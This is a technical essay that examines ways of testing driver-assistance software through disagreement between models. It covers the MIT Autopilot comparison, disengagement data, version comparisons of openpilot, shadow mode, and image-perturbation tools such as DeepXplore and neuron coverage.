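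The share of flags that are correct depends most on how often Autopilot disengaged. The totals imply about fifteen disengagements an hour, which is a high rate. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) reports 525 takeovers in 477 hours for eight Tesla drivers from the same MIT project. Those hours include manual driving, and the paper counts only takeovers with at least ten seconds of automation before and ten seconds of manual driving after, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But if Autopilot disengaged five times an hour instead of fifteen, only about 7% of flags would be correct.

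A precision of 20% may be good enough for searching recordings. The flagged seconds would add up to about 49 of the 420 hours, and they would contain disengagement periods nearly eight times as often as randomly chosen seconds. However, the car's log already lists every disengagement, so finding them doesn't require a second network. The method would add most in the 337 windows where the two systems differed and the driver did nothing. Some of those windows may contain Autopilot errors that resolved without intervention or that the driver overlooked. The evaluation counts them all as false alarms, and Fridman and colleagues report no review of them.

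### A network that learned from Autopilot

If the secondary network copies Autopilot, it is not obvious what a difference between the two means. Let $m(x_t)$ be Autopilot's average steering angle over all the occasions when the view resembled $x_t$. The network's training pushes its output $b_t$ towards this average. The gap between Autopilot's actual angle $a_t$ and the network's output then has two parts:

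$$a_t-b_t=\underbrace{\left(a_t-m(x_t)\right)}_{\text{Autopilot is unusual}}+\underbrace{\left(m(x_t)-b_t\right)}_{\text{the network is inaccurate}}.$$

The left part is large when Autopilot steers differently than it usually does in similar places. The right part is large when the network has failed to learn how Autopilot usually steers, perhaps because it had few examples. Neither part compares Autopilot with correct driving. If Autopilot made the same mistake at every lane split of a certain kind and drivers didn't intervene, the network would learn the mistake and the score would stay low. Shared errors are a problem for any pair of driving models, but they are more likely when one model is trained to copy the other.

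The design is reasonable because a driver supervised Autopilot throughout and would normally have taken over if the car was about to leave its lane. The network therefore learned mostly from steering that the driver had tolerated, so $m(x_t)$ mostly reflects what Autopilot does when the driver doesn't object. Large departures from that are worth looking for. However, the disagreement still measures how unusual the steering is, and the network's own inaccuracy may account for most of it. In the video of their test drive, Fridman and colleagues call Autopilot "by far the superior" of the two systems.

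### The driver's hands on the wheel

The car's steering signal records the position of the wheel, whoever is turning it. In the 2019 version, the researchers label it as the steering of "Autopilot or Human". During the last second of each disengagement period, the score may therefore compare the network with the driver instead of Autopilot. A driver who takes over to change lanes will turn the wheel in a way that a lane-keeping network would not, which can produce a large score on its own. The score would then be detecting a takeover that had already happened rather than predicting it.

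The driver's steering may also affect the data from the seconds before a disengagement. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined takeovers in cars running openpilot or the manufacturer's own assistance system. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system disengaged. The median delay was only 0.08 seconds, or two or three frames of the MIT video, which suggests that most of the contamination would be in the final second.

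It is possible to work out how much that second could matter. Suppose that the group cut each period into six windows and that all the windows from the final second were flagged because of the driver. If the overall recall was 90.4%, recall in the other five seconds must have been

$$\frac{0.904-\tfrac{1}{6}}{\tfrac{5}{6}}\approx 0.885.$$

The drop is only two percentage points, so the driver's steering in the final second can't explain most of the result. A stricter test would have ended each period a second before the disengagement, which would also have removed nearly all the steering by drivers before the system switched off.

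### Takeovers without a failure

Disengagements are a convenient stand-in for failures because the car logs them automatically, but drivers take over for many reasons, and a common one is that they want to go a different way. In Yang and colleagues' data, 324 of the 525 Tesla takeovers were what the researchers call "normal takeovers", which happened at an average of 63 mph with little braking or turning in the ten seconds afterwards. About 42% of all takeovers came within a minute of the car reaching a slip road or a minor road.

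More recent datasets have similar proportions. Wang and Zhou started with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and kept 6,206 (38%) after excluding unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light or sign. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.8% of takeovers in logs from production cars in three Chinese cities concerned navigation, for example when the car failed to follow a right turn on its route. A car that misses a turn may still be steering well, and a second model without the route would not be expected to disagree with it.

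Drivers also take over because they are nervous. A team at the Technical University of Munich tested a research vehicle over 236 km, with a trained safety driver and full access to the software's records. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues judged 6 of the 30 disengagements unnecessary because the car was driving safely and legally. In five of those six, the car was approaching an object it had already detected. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) gives a similar reason for some of the disengagements in California's test reports, where humans initiated 86% of disengagements on average.

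Even a real failure may have nothing to do with steering. Of the other 24 disengagements in Munich, four happened because the car misread traffic lights and six because it waited behind parked vehicles that it should have driven around. Another eight happened because the software lost track of an object, in one case a bus that the car then accelerated towards. If both models drive straight through a red light, a steering score would have little to detect. This matters less for the MIT data than for city driving, because cars using Autopilot on motorways encounter few traffic lights.

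These harmless takeovers create a puzzle for the MIT result. Suppose that a share $h$ of the disengagements had no connection with any difficulty, and that the seconds before them looked like ordinary driving. The score would flag those seconds only as often as it flags ordinary driving, at the false alarm rate $f$. Even if it caught every other disengagement, the average error would be

$$\frac{f+h(1-f)}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{h}{2}.$$

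If 54% of the disengagements were harmless, as the later MIT annotation suggests, the average error would be at least 27%. Allowing for the driver's steering in the final second lowers this minimum to about 22%. The reported error of 9.6% would be possible only if fewer than a fifth of the disengagements were harmless, or somewhat more with the same allowance.

Either the 6,500 disengagements were unusually serious, or the score was also high before many harmless ones. The latter seems more likely, given how common harmless takeovers are in the same project's data, and it would mean that the score responds to something other than Autopilot's mistakes. Exits are one possibility, because the extra lane markings might make the network steer towards the slip road while the driver prepares to leave. But exits can't be the whole explanation, because in the normal takeovers that preceded one, the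 exit came 22 seconds later on average, which is more than 600 metres at that speed. Bends are another possibility, since two models can differ more there.

Autopilot was probably steering steadily before the disengagements. Yang and colleagues found that the wheel angle varied by only 2.2 degrees on average in the ten seconds before a normal takeover. If the MIT disengagements were similar, a disagreement large enough to be flagged would often have come from the second network's steering moving away from Autopilot's steady course. Comparing the scores before tricky and harmless disengagements would show whether this is right.

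The harmless takeovers also lower the estimate of useful flags. If 46% of takeovers are tricky, and the score is equally likely to be high before tricky and harmless ones, the share of useful flags falls from one in five to about one in eleven.

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate useful takeovers from the rest, using disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their program checks the recording of each disengagement for another road user doing something improbable given the driving software's earlier experience. If it finds nothing, it classes the disengagement as "casual" and leaves it out of training. This excludes takeovers made on a whim, but also any case in which the software failed in familiar traffic.

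Ren and colleagues account for takeovers that come too late as well as unnecessary ones. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, their program generates alternative paths. Some are variations on the model's own plans, and others apply the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A trained network scores all the paths, and the program replaces the recorded path only if an alternative scores clearly higher. It replaced about 34% of the recorded paths. The group tested the retrained models in simulated scenes built from real takeovers. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of the scenes, a model trained directly on the recordings in 75.3%, and a model trained on the selectively corrected paths in 81.6%.

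The timing results give some support to the MIT group's choice of a long window. Ren and colleagues found that success rose from 75.3% to 81.5% when corrections could start up to two and a half seconds early instead of only half a second. Useful corrections therefore often start well before the driver acts, and a window that began just before the takeover would miss them. The study's overall result is less encouraging for the MIT evaluation, because it shows that treating every recorded takeover as a correct example loses much of the benefit.

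### The demonstration in the car

Fridman and colleagues also built the method into a Tesla Model S. A dashboard webcam filmed the road, and a Jetson TX2, a small NVIDIA computer for running neural networks, calculated the steering angle from the M1 input. A 23-inch screen over the centre console showed this angle next to the car's own, and displayed "disagreement detected" in red when the two differed strongly.

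The delay from camera to screen was less than 200 milliseconds. The warning takes longer, because the score adds up differences over a second. With a steady difference of five degrees, the score takes 20 frames to reach the threshold, so the driver would get the warning up to 0.87 seconds after the difference began. At 108 km/h, the car travels about 26 metres in that time.

The group drove the car on a motorway in the evening rush hour. They report that the system appeared to work reliably and helped to warn the driver of difficult situations "in multiple instances", but they do not say how many warnings, false alarms or missed situations there were. In the video, the researchers say that the drive was meant to show the system running in real time, and that the evidence for its predictions is in the recorded data. They also regret making the warning text a deeper red as the disagreement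 grew, because it made the two systems look as if they were constantly disagreeing.

If the error rates on the road were the same as in the recordings, a driver would see about seven minutes of warnings in each hour of Autopilot driving, and more than five and a half of those minutes would have no disengagement nearby. The demonstration didn't measure whether drivers would keep paying attention to such a display, or whether a warning would make them take over sooner or more safely. Disengagements can't answer these questions either, because a driver who can see the screen may take over in response to a warning, and the score would then appear to predict a disengagement that it had caused. A road test would need a separate measure of danger, such as how close the car came to the edge of its lane.

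## Comparing driving software on recorded road footage

Recorded footage avoids one difficulty with the MIT road test, because nobody in a recording can react to a warning. It also lets testers run two pieces of software on the same scenes, which is hard to arrange on the road. Successive versions of a driving system meet different traffic and surroundings there, so one version may look better only because its drives were easier. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proposes a statistical method for comparing such unequal sets of drives. Replaying the same footage through both versions removes the inequality, but it makes the test open-loop.

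Road footage is plentiful. *ODD-diLLMma* (Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum) cites figures of a million miles of data every ten hours for Tesla in 2015, and more than 500,000 miles of driving a week by comma.ai's users in 2021. Most driving is repetitive, however, and *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes common scenes as massively overrepresented and novel or dangerous ones as sparse. It rates real recordings as "limited" in their coverage of rare events, which is still better than the "poor" it gives simulation and AI-generated data. A dashcam can record events that nobody anticipated, such as a mattress falling off a lorry.

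Recorded road footage doesn't include a correct answer for how the car should have moved. A dashcam video from the internet usually doesn't include the steering angle of the car that filmed it either, so a tester can't compare a model with the driver. The tester can still run two models on the video and compare their steering, because this requires only the images.

### openpilot as a test subject

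openpilot, comma.ai's driver assistance software, keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead while the driver supervises. By 2023 it worked in more than 250 car models and had driven over 50 million miles, according to Hildebrandt and colleagues. They chose it because it bases its steering on camera images and will process video without modification.

Openpilot's code is public and old versions remain available, so a researcher can take someone else's video from another country and find out how the 2022 software would have steered, then do the same with the 2023 software. By contrast, Fridman and colleagues at MIT could read Autopilot's steering only on roads where a Tesla had driven under its control.

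*Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) reports that comma.ai had not released the training process or most of the data behind Supercombo, the network inside openpilot. The researchers built and trained their own version, OP-Deepdive, and deployed both models together to compare them on real roads. A rebuilt network like this could also serve as a secondary system whose training data outsiders can inspect.

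Other researchers have tested openpilot by constructing inputs. *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification* uses a program that analyses the network and generates an input on which the network violates a safety property. Unlike a comparison of versions, this method requires someone to specify the property first, which is the hard part for steering on an arbitrary road image.

### DiffTest4AV

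Trey Woodlief, Carl Hildebrandt and Sebastian Elbaum at the University of Virginia built DiffTest4AV, a testing framework based on comparing versions of a driving system. They presented it at a software engineering conference in April 2025, in *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs*. The framework gives the same images to several versions and then filters the differences in three steps. Each step deals with a problem that compiler testers didn't have, or had in a milder form.

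1. **Is the difference meaningful?** Many steering outputs can be acceptable for the same image, so DiffTest4AV uses statistical analysis to separate meaningful variation from the rest. Suppose five versions enter a gentle bend and output 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 degrees. They all differ, and nobody should care. If the last version outputs −20 instead, the gap is far outside the usual spread and deserves attention.
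2. **How severe is it?** Rare scenes are too numerous for anyone to explore them all, so the framework grades differences by severity. The grading is needed because an unusual difference can still be trivial. On an empty straight road where the versions normally agree to a tenth of a degree, a gap of half a degree stands out statistically, but a reviewer with a few hours to spend should look at the 30-degree gaps first.
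3. **Does it last?** A car steers in a continuous loop, with a new image and a new command many times a second, and a single bad command has little time to act before the next one replaces it. DiffTest4AV therefore analyses the sequence of outputs and looks for errors that persist.

Some arithmetic shows how much the third step matters. If a car travels at speed $v$ with a curvature error $\Delta\kappa$ for a time $T$, it moves sideways by roughly

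$$y\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^2\,\Delta\kappa\,T^2.$$

The example car has 2.9 metres between its axles. If it travels at 108 km/h with the steering wheel five degrees away from where it should be, it will be 0.9 metres off course after one second, which on many roads puts a wheel over the line. After a twentieth of a second, the interval between two outputs of openpilot's model, it will be about two millimetres off. It will also point very slightly in the wrong direction, but the following commands can correct that. The real effect of one bad frame is even smaller, because the steering motor needs time to turn the wheel.

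A persistence check can also be too strict. A model that hesitates for half a second at a lane split and then recovers has made a real mistake, but a rule that requires a full second of disagreement will discard it.

Woodlief and colleagues ran five versions of openpilot on three image datasets, and their framework detected severe, long-lasting failures with high statistical confidence. The datasets contain no record of correct behaviour, so the evidence for a failure is the difference between versions. Unlike the MIT sum, the framework measures the size and duration of a difference separately.

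### Flagged images inside and outside openpilot's limits

*ODD-diLLMma*, by the same three researchers, shows more concretely what version comparison finds, although it used a simpler rule and had a different purpose. It is about the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which a manufacturer designed its system. comma.ai warns, for example, that openpilot may not work properly in heavy rain, in sharp curves, on slip roads or at intersections. Hildebrandt and colleagues wanted to know how much existing footage falls within such limits.

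To select images, the study ran three versions of openpilot from 2022 and 2023 on 84 hours of video, about 4.6 million images. It counted an image as a failure of at least one version if any two versions differed by more than 45 degrees, and as a pass if all three were within one degree of each other. About 2% of the images were failures and 13% were passes. The study didn't use the other 85%.

The 45-degree limit is very high. If it refers to the steering wheel, it is the difference between driving straight and following a bend with a radius of about 55 metres. The MIT function clips each angle at ten degrees, so it would not register the full gap. However, the rule applies to single images and does not check whether a disagreement lasts. In an hour of video at 20 frames a second, 2% of frames could be one continuous disagreement of 72 seconds or 1,440 isolated disagreements of one frame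 each, which would have very different consequences for a moving car. The researchers acknowledge that their limits may not fully capture true failures.

They then drew 250 passes and 250 failures at random from each of three sets of footage. They checked each image by eye against 11 conditions to judge whether it was within openpilot's limits.

| Footage | Length | Passes within the limits | Failures within the limits |
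|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, 2016 | 7 hours | 76.4% | 30.8% |
| comma.ai, comma2k19 | 34 hours | 88.8% | 26.4% |
| Dashcam videos from around the world | 43 hours | 54.8% | 18.4% |

Across the three sets, 189 of the 750 failures, or a quarter, came from conditions in which openpilot is supposed to work. These failures are the most useful to a developer. Some of them are odd cases, because the written limits didn't exclude everything they should have. One image from comma2k19 shows a drive-through and another a hiking trail, and both counted as within the limits.

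The other three quarters are harder to interpret. Hildebrandt and colleagues estimate that the dashcam videos contain 178,199 passes and 11,046 failures within the limits. Combining these totals with the percentages in the table gives about 147,000 passes and 49,000 failures outside them. Among images that the rule classified, one in 17 failed within the limits and one in four failed outside them. Large disagreements are therefore more common where comma.ai expects trouble, which is some evidence that they are related to difficulty. But failing images most often violated the condition about intersections, where several routes may be drivable. Some of the increase could therefore come from legitimate differences, which DiffTest4AV's statistical step is meant to handle.

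The study also tested whether a language model that accepts images could do the sorting. From the 250 failures in the 2016 footage, GPT-4V, OpenAI's model of 2023, selected 25 as being within the limits. It was right about 19 of these but missed 58 others that were also within the limits. On the comma2k19 footage, an open-source model with a tuned prompt found 53 of the 66 images within the limits, but a developer would have had to look through 156 images to get them. Both models are now old, but it still makes sense to use disagreement to produce a long list of candidates and a second program to remove scenes for which the software was never intended.

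### What a comparison between versions can find

The main benefit for developers is catching regressions, where an update makes the software worse at something it used to do well. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends differential testing for teams that keep revising their models and training data, because running the same inputs through successive versions tests directly for changes caused by an update. An average score over a test set may hide these changes. If an update improves steering on a thousand wet bends but ruins it on ten tunnel entrances, the average goes up, but a list of the largest differences will include the tunnels.

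The flags will also include many of the wet bends, because an improvement changes the steering just as a regression does. Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore interpret a large gap as either an input that an earlier version couldn't handle or a regression in the latest one. Some differences are deliberate, such as those caused by comma.ai's change to where openpilot's planned path begins, so anyone reviewing the flags has to know what the update was supposed to change.

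Comparing more than two versions helps a little because their order is known. If four successive versions output about 5 degrees for an image and the newest outputs −20, an error in the latest update is the most obvious explanation. If the two oldest output −20 and the three newest output 5, an update probably fixed something. These patterns are only clues, since the newest version might be the first to detect a closed lane.

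Versions of the same driving software have a lot in common, because one company builds them, often from the same recordings and with similar networks. If every version has inherited a mistake, comparing them will not reveal it. *ODD-diLLMma* puts steering agreement within one degree in its "pass" category and calls it a strong indication of correct behaviour. This evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, since the versions may also agree because nothing relevant changed between 2022 and 2023.

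The more two programs share, the more clearly a difference between them points to a fault. *Scalpel* (2025) looks for bugs in the software frameworks that run neural networks by running the same network on two of them, one made for data centres and one made for vehicles. The inputs come from recorded driving data such as KITTI, a public dataset. Because the network and the image are identical, any discrepancy beyond rounding suggests a bug in a framework rather than a legitimate difference in driving style. But the comparison can't detect that the network itself steers badly, because it will steer equally badly on both frameworks. Versions of openpilot share less than Scalpel's two setups but more than the MIT pairing of two systems from different developers, although the MIT group made its pair less independent by training its network to copy Autopilot.

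### Shadow mode

Stored footage contains only what someone recorded and kept. Shadow mode, also known as silent testing, moves the comparison into customers' cars. The new software receives live sensor data and computes outputs, but it isn't connected to the steering or brakes. A program in the car compares those outputs with a reference, and if the mismatch is large enough, the car saves the data for upload.

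Shadow mode can compare the silent model's steering with that of either the human driver or the active driving software. When a human is driving, every trip is a test, including trips on roads where the customer never switches on the driver assistance. But people change lanes and turn into petrol stations, and a model that doesn't have their route will disagree with them each time. When the active software is driving, shadow mode compares two versions on live roads and can find differences that never led to a disengagement. In both cases, even a long shadow test is an open-loop test of the silent model.

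The best-known example is Tesla's "data engine". Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, put together an account of it from Tesla's presentations and other sources:

1. Tesla trains a network on an initial dataset and deploys it in shadow mode in customers' cars.
2. More than 200 triggers look for signs that the network is inaccurate, and decide which data to collect.
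3. Software labels the collected data automatically, and Tesla updates its tests to cover the new cases.
4. Tesla retrains the network, evaluates it and sends it out again in shadow mode.

Ullrich and colleagues describe triggers that detect discrepancies in predictions about surrounding objects, such as their position, speed and acceleration, but they don't mention a trigger for steering. One would be easy to add, and a company that runs a silent planner in its cars has an obvious reason to compare the planner's path with the driver's, but it is an inference that Tesla does this. There is no public basis for estimating how many mismatches turn out to be mistakes. Tesla also doesn't explain how it decides that a network is safe enough to move from silent testing to controlling the car, which Ullrich and colleagues regard as essential.

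A fleet needs a much stricter rule than the MIT experiment did, as a rough calculation shows. In 2021, comma.ai's users drove 500,000 miles a week, or about 16,700 hours at an average of 30 mph. If both error rates were 9.6%, the MIT threshold would flag about 421 seconds of each hour, or almost 2,000 hours of video a week. A company willing to upload and label 20 hours a week would have to raise the threshold until it selected about one second in 830. At that level, the rule finds only very large disagreements and might miss the modest, lasting ones that slowly carry a car out of its lane.

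Reis and colleagues at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe classify shadow mode as an "error-based" trigger, because it reacts to a deviation between expected and observed behaviour. They group it with triggers that assess each moment without comparing it to the data a company already has. This is a weakness for collecting training data. If two models disagree at a badly painted motorway exit, every car in the fleet that passes the exit may upload the same scene, and a network learns very little from the thousandth copy. As an alternative, they discuss a trigger that scores a new scene by how similar it is to scenes already in the dataset or how much variety it would add. A fleet could combine the two and upload a disagreement only if the scene is also new.

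*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, describes how such combinations can run inside a vehicle. An engineer describes the data to collect in ordinary language, and a language model translates the request into yes-or-no conditions joined by "and" and "not". Software in the vehicle keeps the latest sensor values in a cache, checks the conditions as new values arrive, and saves the cache when all of them are met. A steering trigger could require a high disagreement score and a speed above 50 km/h, and exclude moments when the indicator is on. That would remove most deliberate turns and lane changes, but also any mistakes the software makes during them. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues tested the scheme on requests about what the sensors detect, such as finding people in view, so its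 value for steering disagreement is untested.

Data that a fleet collects through disagreement also represents ordinary driving poorly. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt and colleagues report that 46.4% of the images they sampled from comma.ai's 2016 footage were outside openpilot's limits, and they present this as a finding about the dataset. But half of that sample consisted of large disagreements, which made up only about 2 in 15 of the images the rule classified as passes or failures. If the 2016 footage had the same mix as the whole collection, correcting for this would lower the figure to about 30%, and that estimate still leaves out the 85% of images that were neither passes nor failures. A company that retrains on flagged clips would have the same problem, and would need a separate random sample of its customers' driving to check that the new network hasn't become worse on ordinary roads.

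## Searching for images on which driving models disagree

Stored footage and shadow mode both depend on something unusual happening in front of a camera. A developer can instead take an ordinary photograph of a road and alter it until two driving models steer differently. DeepXplore, a system built by Pei and colleagues, did this automatically in 2017. It calculates its changes from the networks' internal weights, so the MIT group couldn't have run it on Autopilot, because they had only Autopilot's steering angle.

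### How DeepXplore alters an image

DeepXplore starts with several networks trained for the same task and a photograph, called the seed, on which they all agree. It picks one network at random and looks for a change that will separate this network from the others. To do so it calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel would affect each network's output. Training also relies on gradients, but there the image stays fixed and the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The program takes a small step in the direction the gradient indicates, and repeats this until the outputs differ:

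$$x\leftarrow x+s\,\nabla_x\,\text{obj}(x),$$

where $x$ is the image and $s$ the size of the step. The quantity it tries to increase is

$$\text{obj}(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}F_i(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2f_n(x).$$

Pei and colleagues wrote this objective for networks that sort images into classes. $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, the class that every network assigned to the seed. The sum is high when the other networks still give $c$ a high probability. The middle term lowers the objective when the chosen network $j$ also gives $c$ a high probability, and $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of that term. In the last term, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that no test image has activated so far, and $\lambda_2$ sets the weight given to activating it.

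A steering network outputs an angle instead of class probabilities. Pei and colleagues don't print a version of the objective for angles, but the simplest one replaces the probability with the angle. Suppose left is positive, three networks all output 5 degrees, and the program can only change the brightness. Making every pixel one level darker lowers the outputs of networks A and B by 0.01 degrees each and that of network C by 0.1 degrees. With $\lambda_1=1$ and no neuron term, each level of darkening raises the objective by 0.08, so the program darkens the image. If the effects stay constant, after 100 levels A and B steer 4 degrees to the left and C steers 5 degrees to the right.

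With $\lambda_1=0.1$ the program would brighten the image instead. C would then steer further and further left, and the outputs would separate without any network changing direction. The substitute also has a flaw that the original lacks. Because angles aren't capped at 1 as probabilities are, the sum also rewards images on which A and B steer too sharply.

If the search could change every pixel freely, it might produce patterns that no camera would record. DeepXplore therefore allowed three kinds of change to photographs, and kept pixel values between 0 and 255:

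- **Lighting.** The program adds the same amount to every pixel or subtracts it from every pixel.
- **One rectangle.** It changes only the pixels inside a small rectangle, as if someone had covered part of the lens.
- **Small dark spots.** It darkens several tiny rectangles, to imitate dirt on the lens.

The lighting rule leaves only one quantity to vary, so a gradient is hardly necessary. There are at most 510 whole-number shifts in brightness, and a program could try them all. Pei and colleagues did this in later work on simple image changes. Trying every shift also gives a stronger result, because it can establish that none makes the models disagree on a given image, whereas a gradient search might miss one that does. If the rectangle measures 50 by 50 pixels in colour, by contrast, the search can set 7,500 values separately.

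### What the driving counts measure

For the driving experiment, the group trained three variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 on recordings from around Mountain View, California, which the online education company Udacity had published for a contest. DAVE-orig copied NVIDIA's design. DAVE-norminit left out a layer that rescales the input and started training from differently scaled random weights. DAVE-dropout had fewer layers and randomly switched off some units during training. For each network, DeepXplore then started from 2,000 test images:

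| Network | Neurons | Mean squared error | Differences found | Share of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 0.0009 | 1,720 | 86.0% |
| DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 0.0006 | 1,866 | 93.3% |
| DAVE-dropout | 844 | 0.0004 | 1,930 | 96.5% |

The search took about half a second on a laptop to find the first disagreement. Pei and colleagues used only lighting changes for these counts, so a change in brightness was enough to make the networks disagree on most of the photographs, even though all three had very small errors on unaltered images.

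Those small errors are less impressive than they look. The group reported one minus the mean squared error as "accuracy", which gives 99.91% for DAVE-orig, but this figure depends on the unit used for steering angles. A network that is typically wrong by 2 degrees has an accuracy of 99.88% if the angles are in radians and −300% if they are in degrees. The group also split the images randomly between training and testing. Because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, many test images probably had a close copy in the training data.

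The counts are hard to interpret because neither version of the paper specifies how far apart two steering angles had to be to count as different. The illustrations show arrows pointing in different directions, which suggests that direction mattered. A rule based on direction alone would also flag a change from 0.1 degrees left to 0.1 degrees right. Another option is to sort angles into left, straight and right, as Codevilla and colleagues did and as *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), a study of attacks on steering networks, also does. DeepXplore's objective would work as written with these classes, although tiny differences near a cut-off would still count. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that it is difficult to decide in advance how large a steering error must be to count, even when the right angle is known.

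The choice of disagreement rule could greatly change the result. In the example with networks A, B and C, a rule that requires a gap of 1 degree flags the image after 12 levels of darkening, which a viewer might not notice. Requiring opposite steering directions takes more than 50 levels. Requiring a gap of 20 degrees takes more than 220, which would make most photographs almost black. Pei and colleagues don't report how dark or bright their altered images became.

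Even with a clear rule, the counts would measure differences, not errors. They are labeled difference-inducing inputs in the published table but "erroneous behaviors" in the surrounding text. For lighting changes, it would have been fairly easy to check how often a difference came from a large steering error, and in which network, by comparing each network's steering angle with the driver's. Udacity's recordings include the driver's angle, which is as good a reference for the altered image as for the original because the road doesn't move when the picture gets darker. The exception is an image too dark to show the road, for which no steering angle would be right.

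A later reimplementation did use stored answers, though for traffic signs. Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, took three networks that correctly recognised 88.6%, 90.7% and 91.8% of ordinary sign images. They covered parts of the signs in test images until the networks disagreed. On the resulting set, which also included unaltered images on which the networks already disagreed, the networks were right only 23.8%, 58.6% and 57.1% of the time, so in this case disagreement did come with many errors. Gao and Han kept the original labels instead of using the networks' majority vote, which they had found was sometimes wrong.

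They then added the altered images to the training data, and accuracy on these images rose to 85.5%, 90.0% and 90.4%. Two comparison runs with the same number of other added images produced only slight gains, so the altered images did teach the networks something about covered signs. However, the description implies that the networks were tested on the same altered images they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't establish how well they would recognise new ones.

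### Finding the same weakness many times

A count of 1,930 differences can include the same weakness many times. If Udacity's camera recorded 20 frames a second, the 45,567 images in the dataset cover about 38 minutes of driving, and 2,000 random seeds amount to one every 1.1 seconds on average, so several seeds will show the same bend. If a network relies too heavily on a bright line at the edge of the road, darkening any of these pictures may produce a difference, and each difference adds one to the count.

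The problem is more obvious when a program keeps altering an image after its first success. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that does this for networks that classify images, saving promising altered images and using them as new starting points. From 20 original images, it produced 89 that fooled one network, compared with 13 for DeepXplore. Averaged over six networks, it produced 339% more. The paper presents this as an advantage, but a developer with 89 variations on at most 20 pictures may have no more to fix than a developer with 13.

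A more useful count would group the differences by cause. Pei and colleagues showed how this can work with handwritten digits. They trained one network on correct data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1", then used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network read as 9 and the second as 1. By searching the training set for the pictures most similar to these images, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. Many differences therefore came from a single fault in the data. The same search could trace a steering difference to training frames with bad steering labels, but this would be harder, because in the digit experiment the researchers had planted the fault and had a clean network for comparison.

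### Neuron coverage as a guide

The neuron term in DeepXplore's objective is meant to make the search more varied. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test images and $t$ the output above which a neuron counts as active, then

$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

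The idea of measuring how many neurons a test activates comes from software testing, where developers measure how many lines of code their tests run. Counting lines is useless for a neural network because what the network has learned is in its weights. Pei and colleagues found that ten random images ran every line of code in all 15 networks they tested but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons, and less than 4% in the driving networks. They also showed that the active neurons depend on what an image contains. Two pictures of the same handwritten digit shared about 74 of 84 active neurons, while pictures of different digits shared about 46.

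This is a reasonable case for using coverage to tell images apart, but it doesn't show that a set of images with high coverage is a thorough test. Pei and colleagues motivate the measure with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars and might mistake a clown for a car, because few test images activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. But coverage counts each neuron separately, so a picture of an ordinary nose and another of a red car would cover the same two neurons as a picture of the clown. Similarly, images of a dry tunnel and a wet open road could cover the neurons for "tunnel" and "wet" without testing the network on a wet tunnel.

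Coverage also reaches its maximum too quickly to separate short tests from long ones. DeepXplore activated every neuron in the three driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds, and testing for longer can't raise coverage any further. Coverage also depends on the threshold $t$. When Gao and Han varied it, coverage by ten generated images fell from about 95% at the lowest threshold to zero at the highest.

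*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a study of steering networks, offers more direct evidence for coverage as a guide. It tested three entries from the Udacity contest and found statistically significant correlations between an image's coverage and the network's steering angle. Two of the correlations were weak, at −0.10 and −0.11. The third was strong, at 0.78, but it is doubtful support for using coverage, because it means that this network activated more neurons the further it steered towards one side. A search for high coverage might therefore simply collect bends in that direction. The correlations also don't show whether the networks steer correctly.

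In the convolutional layers, a neuron computes a response to the same pattern at each position in the image, and Tian and colleagues average these responses into a single number. A neuron that responds to lane markings may therefore have the same average whether the marking is on the left or the right, which is a further problem because steering depends on the marking's position.

Guo and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which neurons to activate. One rule picked neurons that earlier tests had activated often, and another picked neurons they had activated rarely. The two rules gave similar coverage, which suggests that it matters little which neurons the search targets, at least on the two networks in that comparison.

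### Comparing one model with itself

DLFuzz and DeepTest need only one model, which makes them practical for a developer who doesn't have a second. They alter an image in a way that shouldn't change the right answer, then check whether the model's output changes. But this tests whether the model is stable, and a stable model may be wrong. A network that always outputs zero degrees would pass. A network that steers toward the divider at every lane split would also pass if it did so in both rain and sunshine, whereas a second model might steer differently and reveal the mistake.

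DLFuzz relies on image changes too small for people to notice. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 images it generated and found none in which the object had become something else. They tested it only on images of digits and everyday objects, where a changed class is clearly a mistake if the picture looks the same. A predicted steering angle always changes a little when the image changes, so using the method for driving requires a tolerance for small differences in angle.

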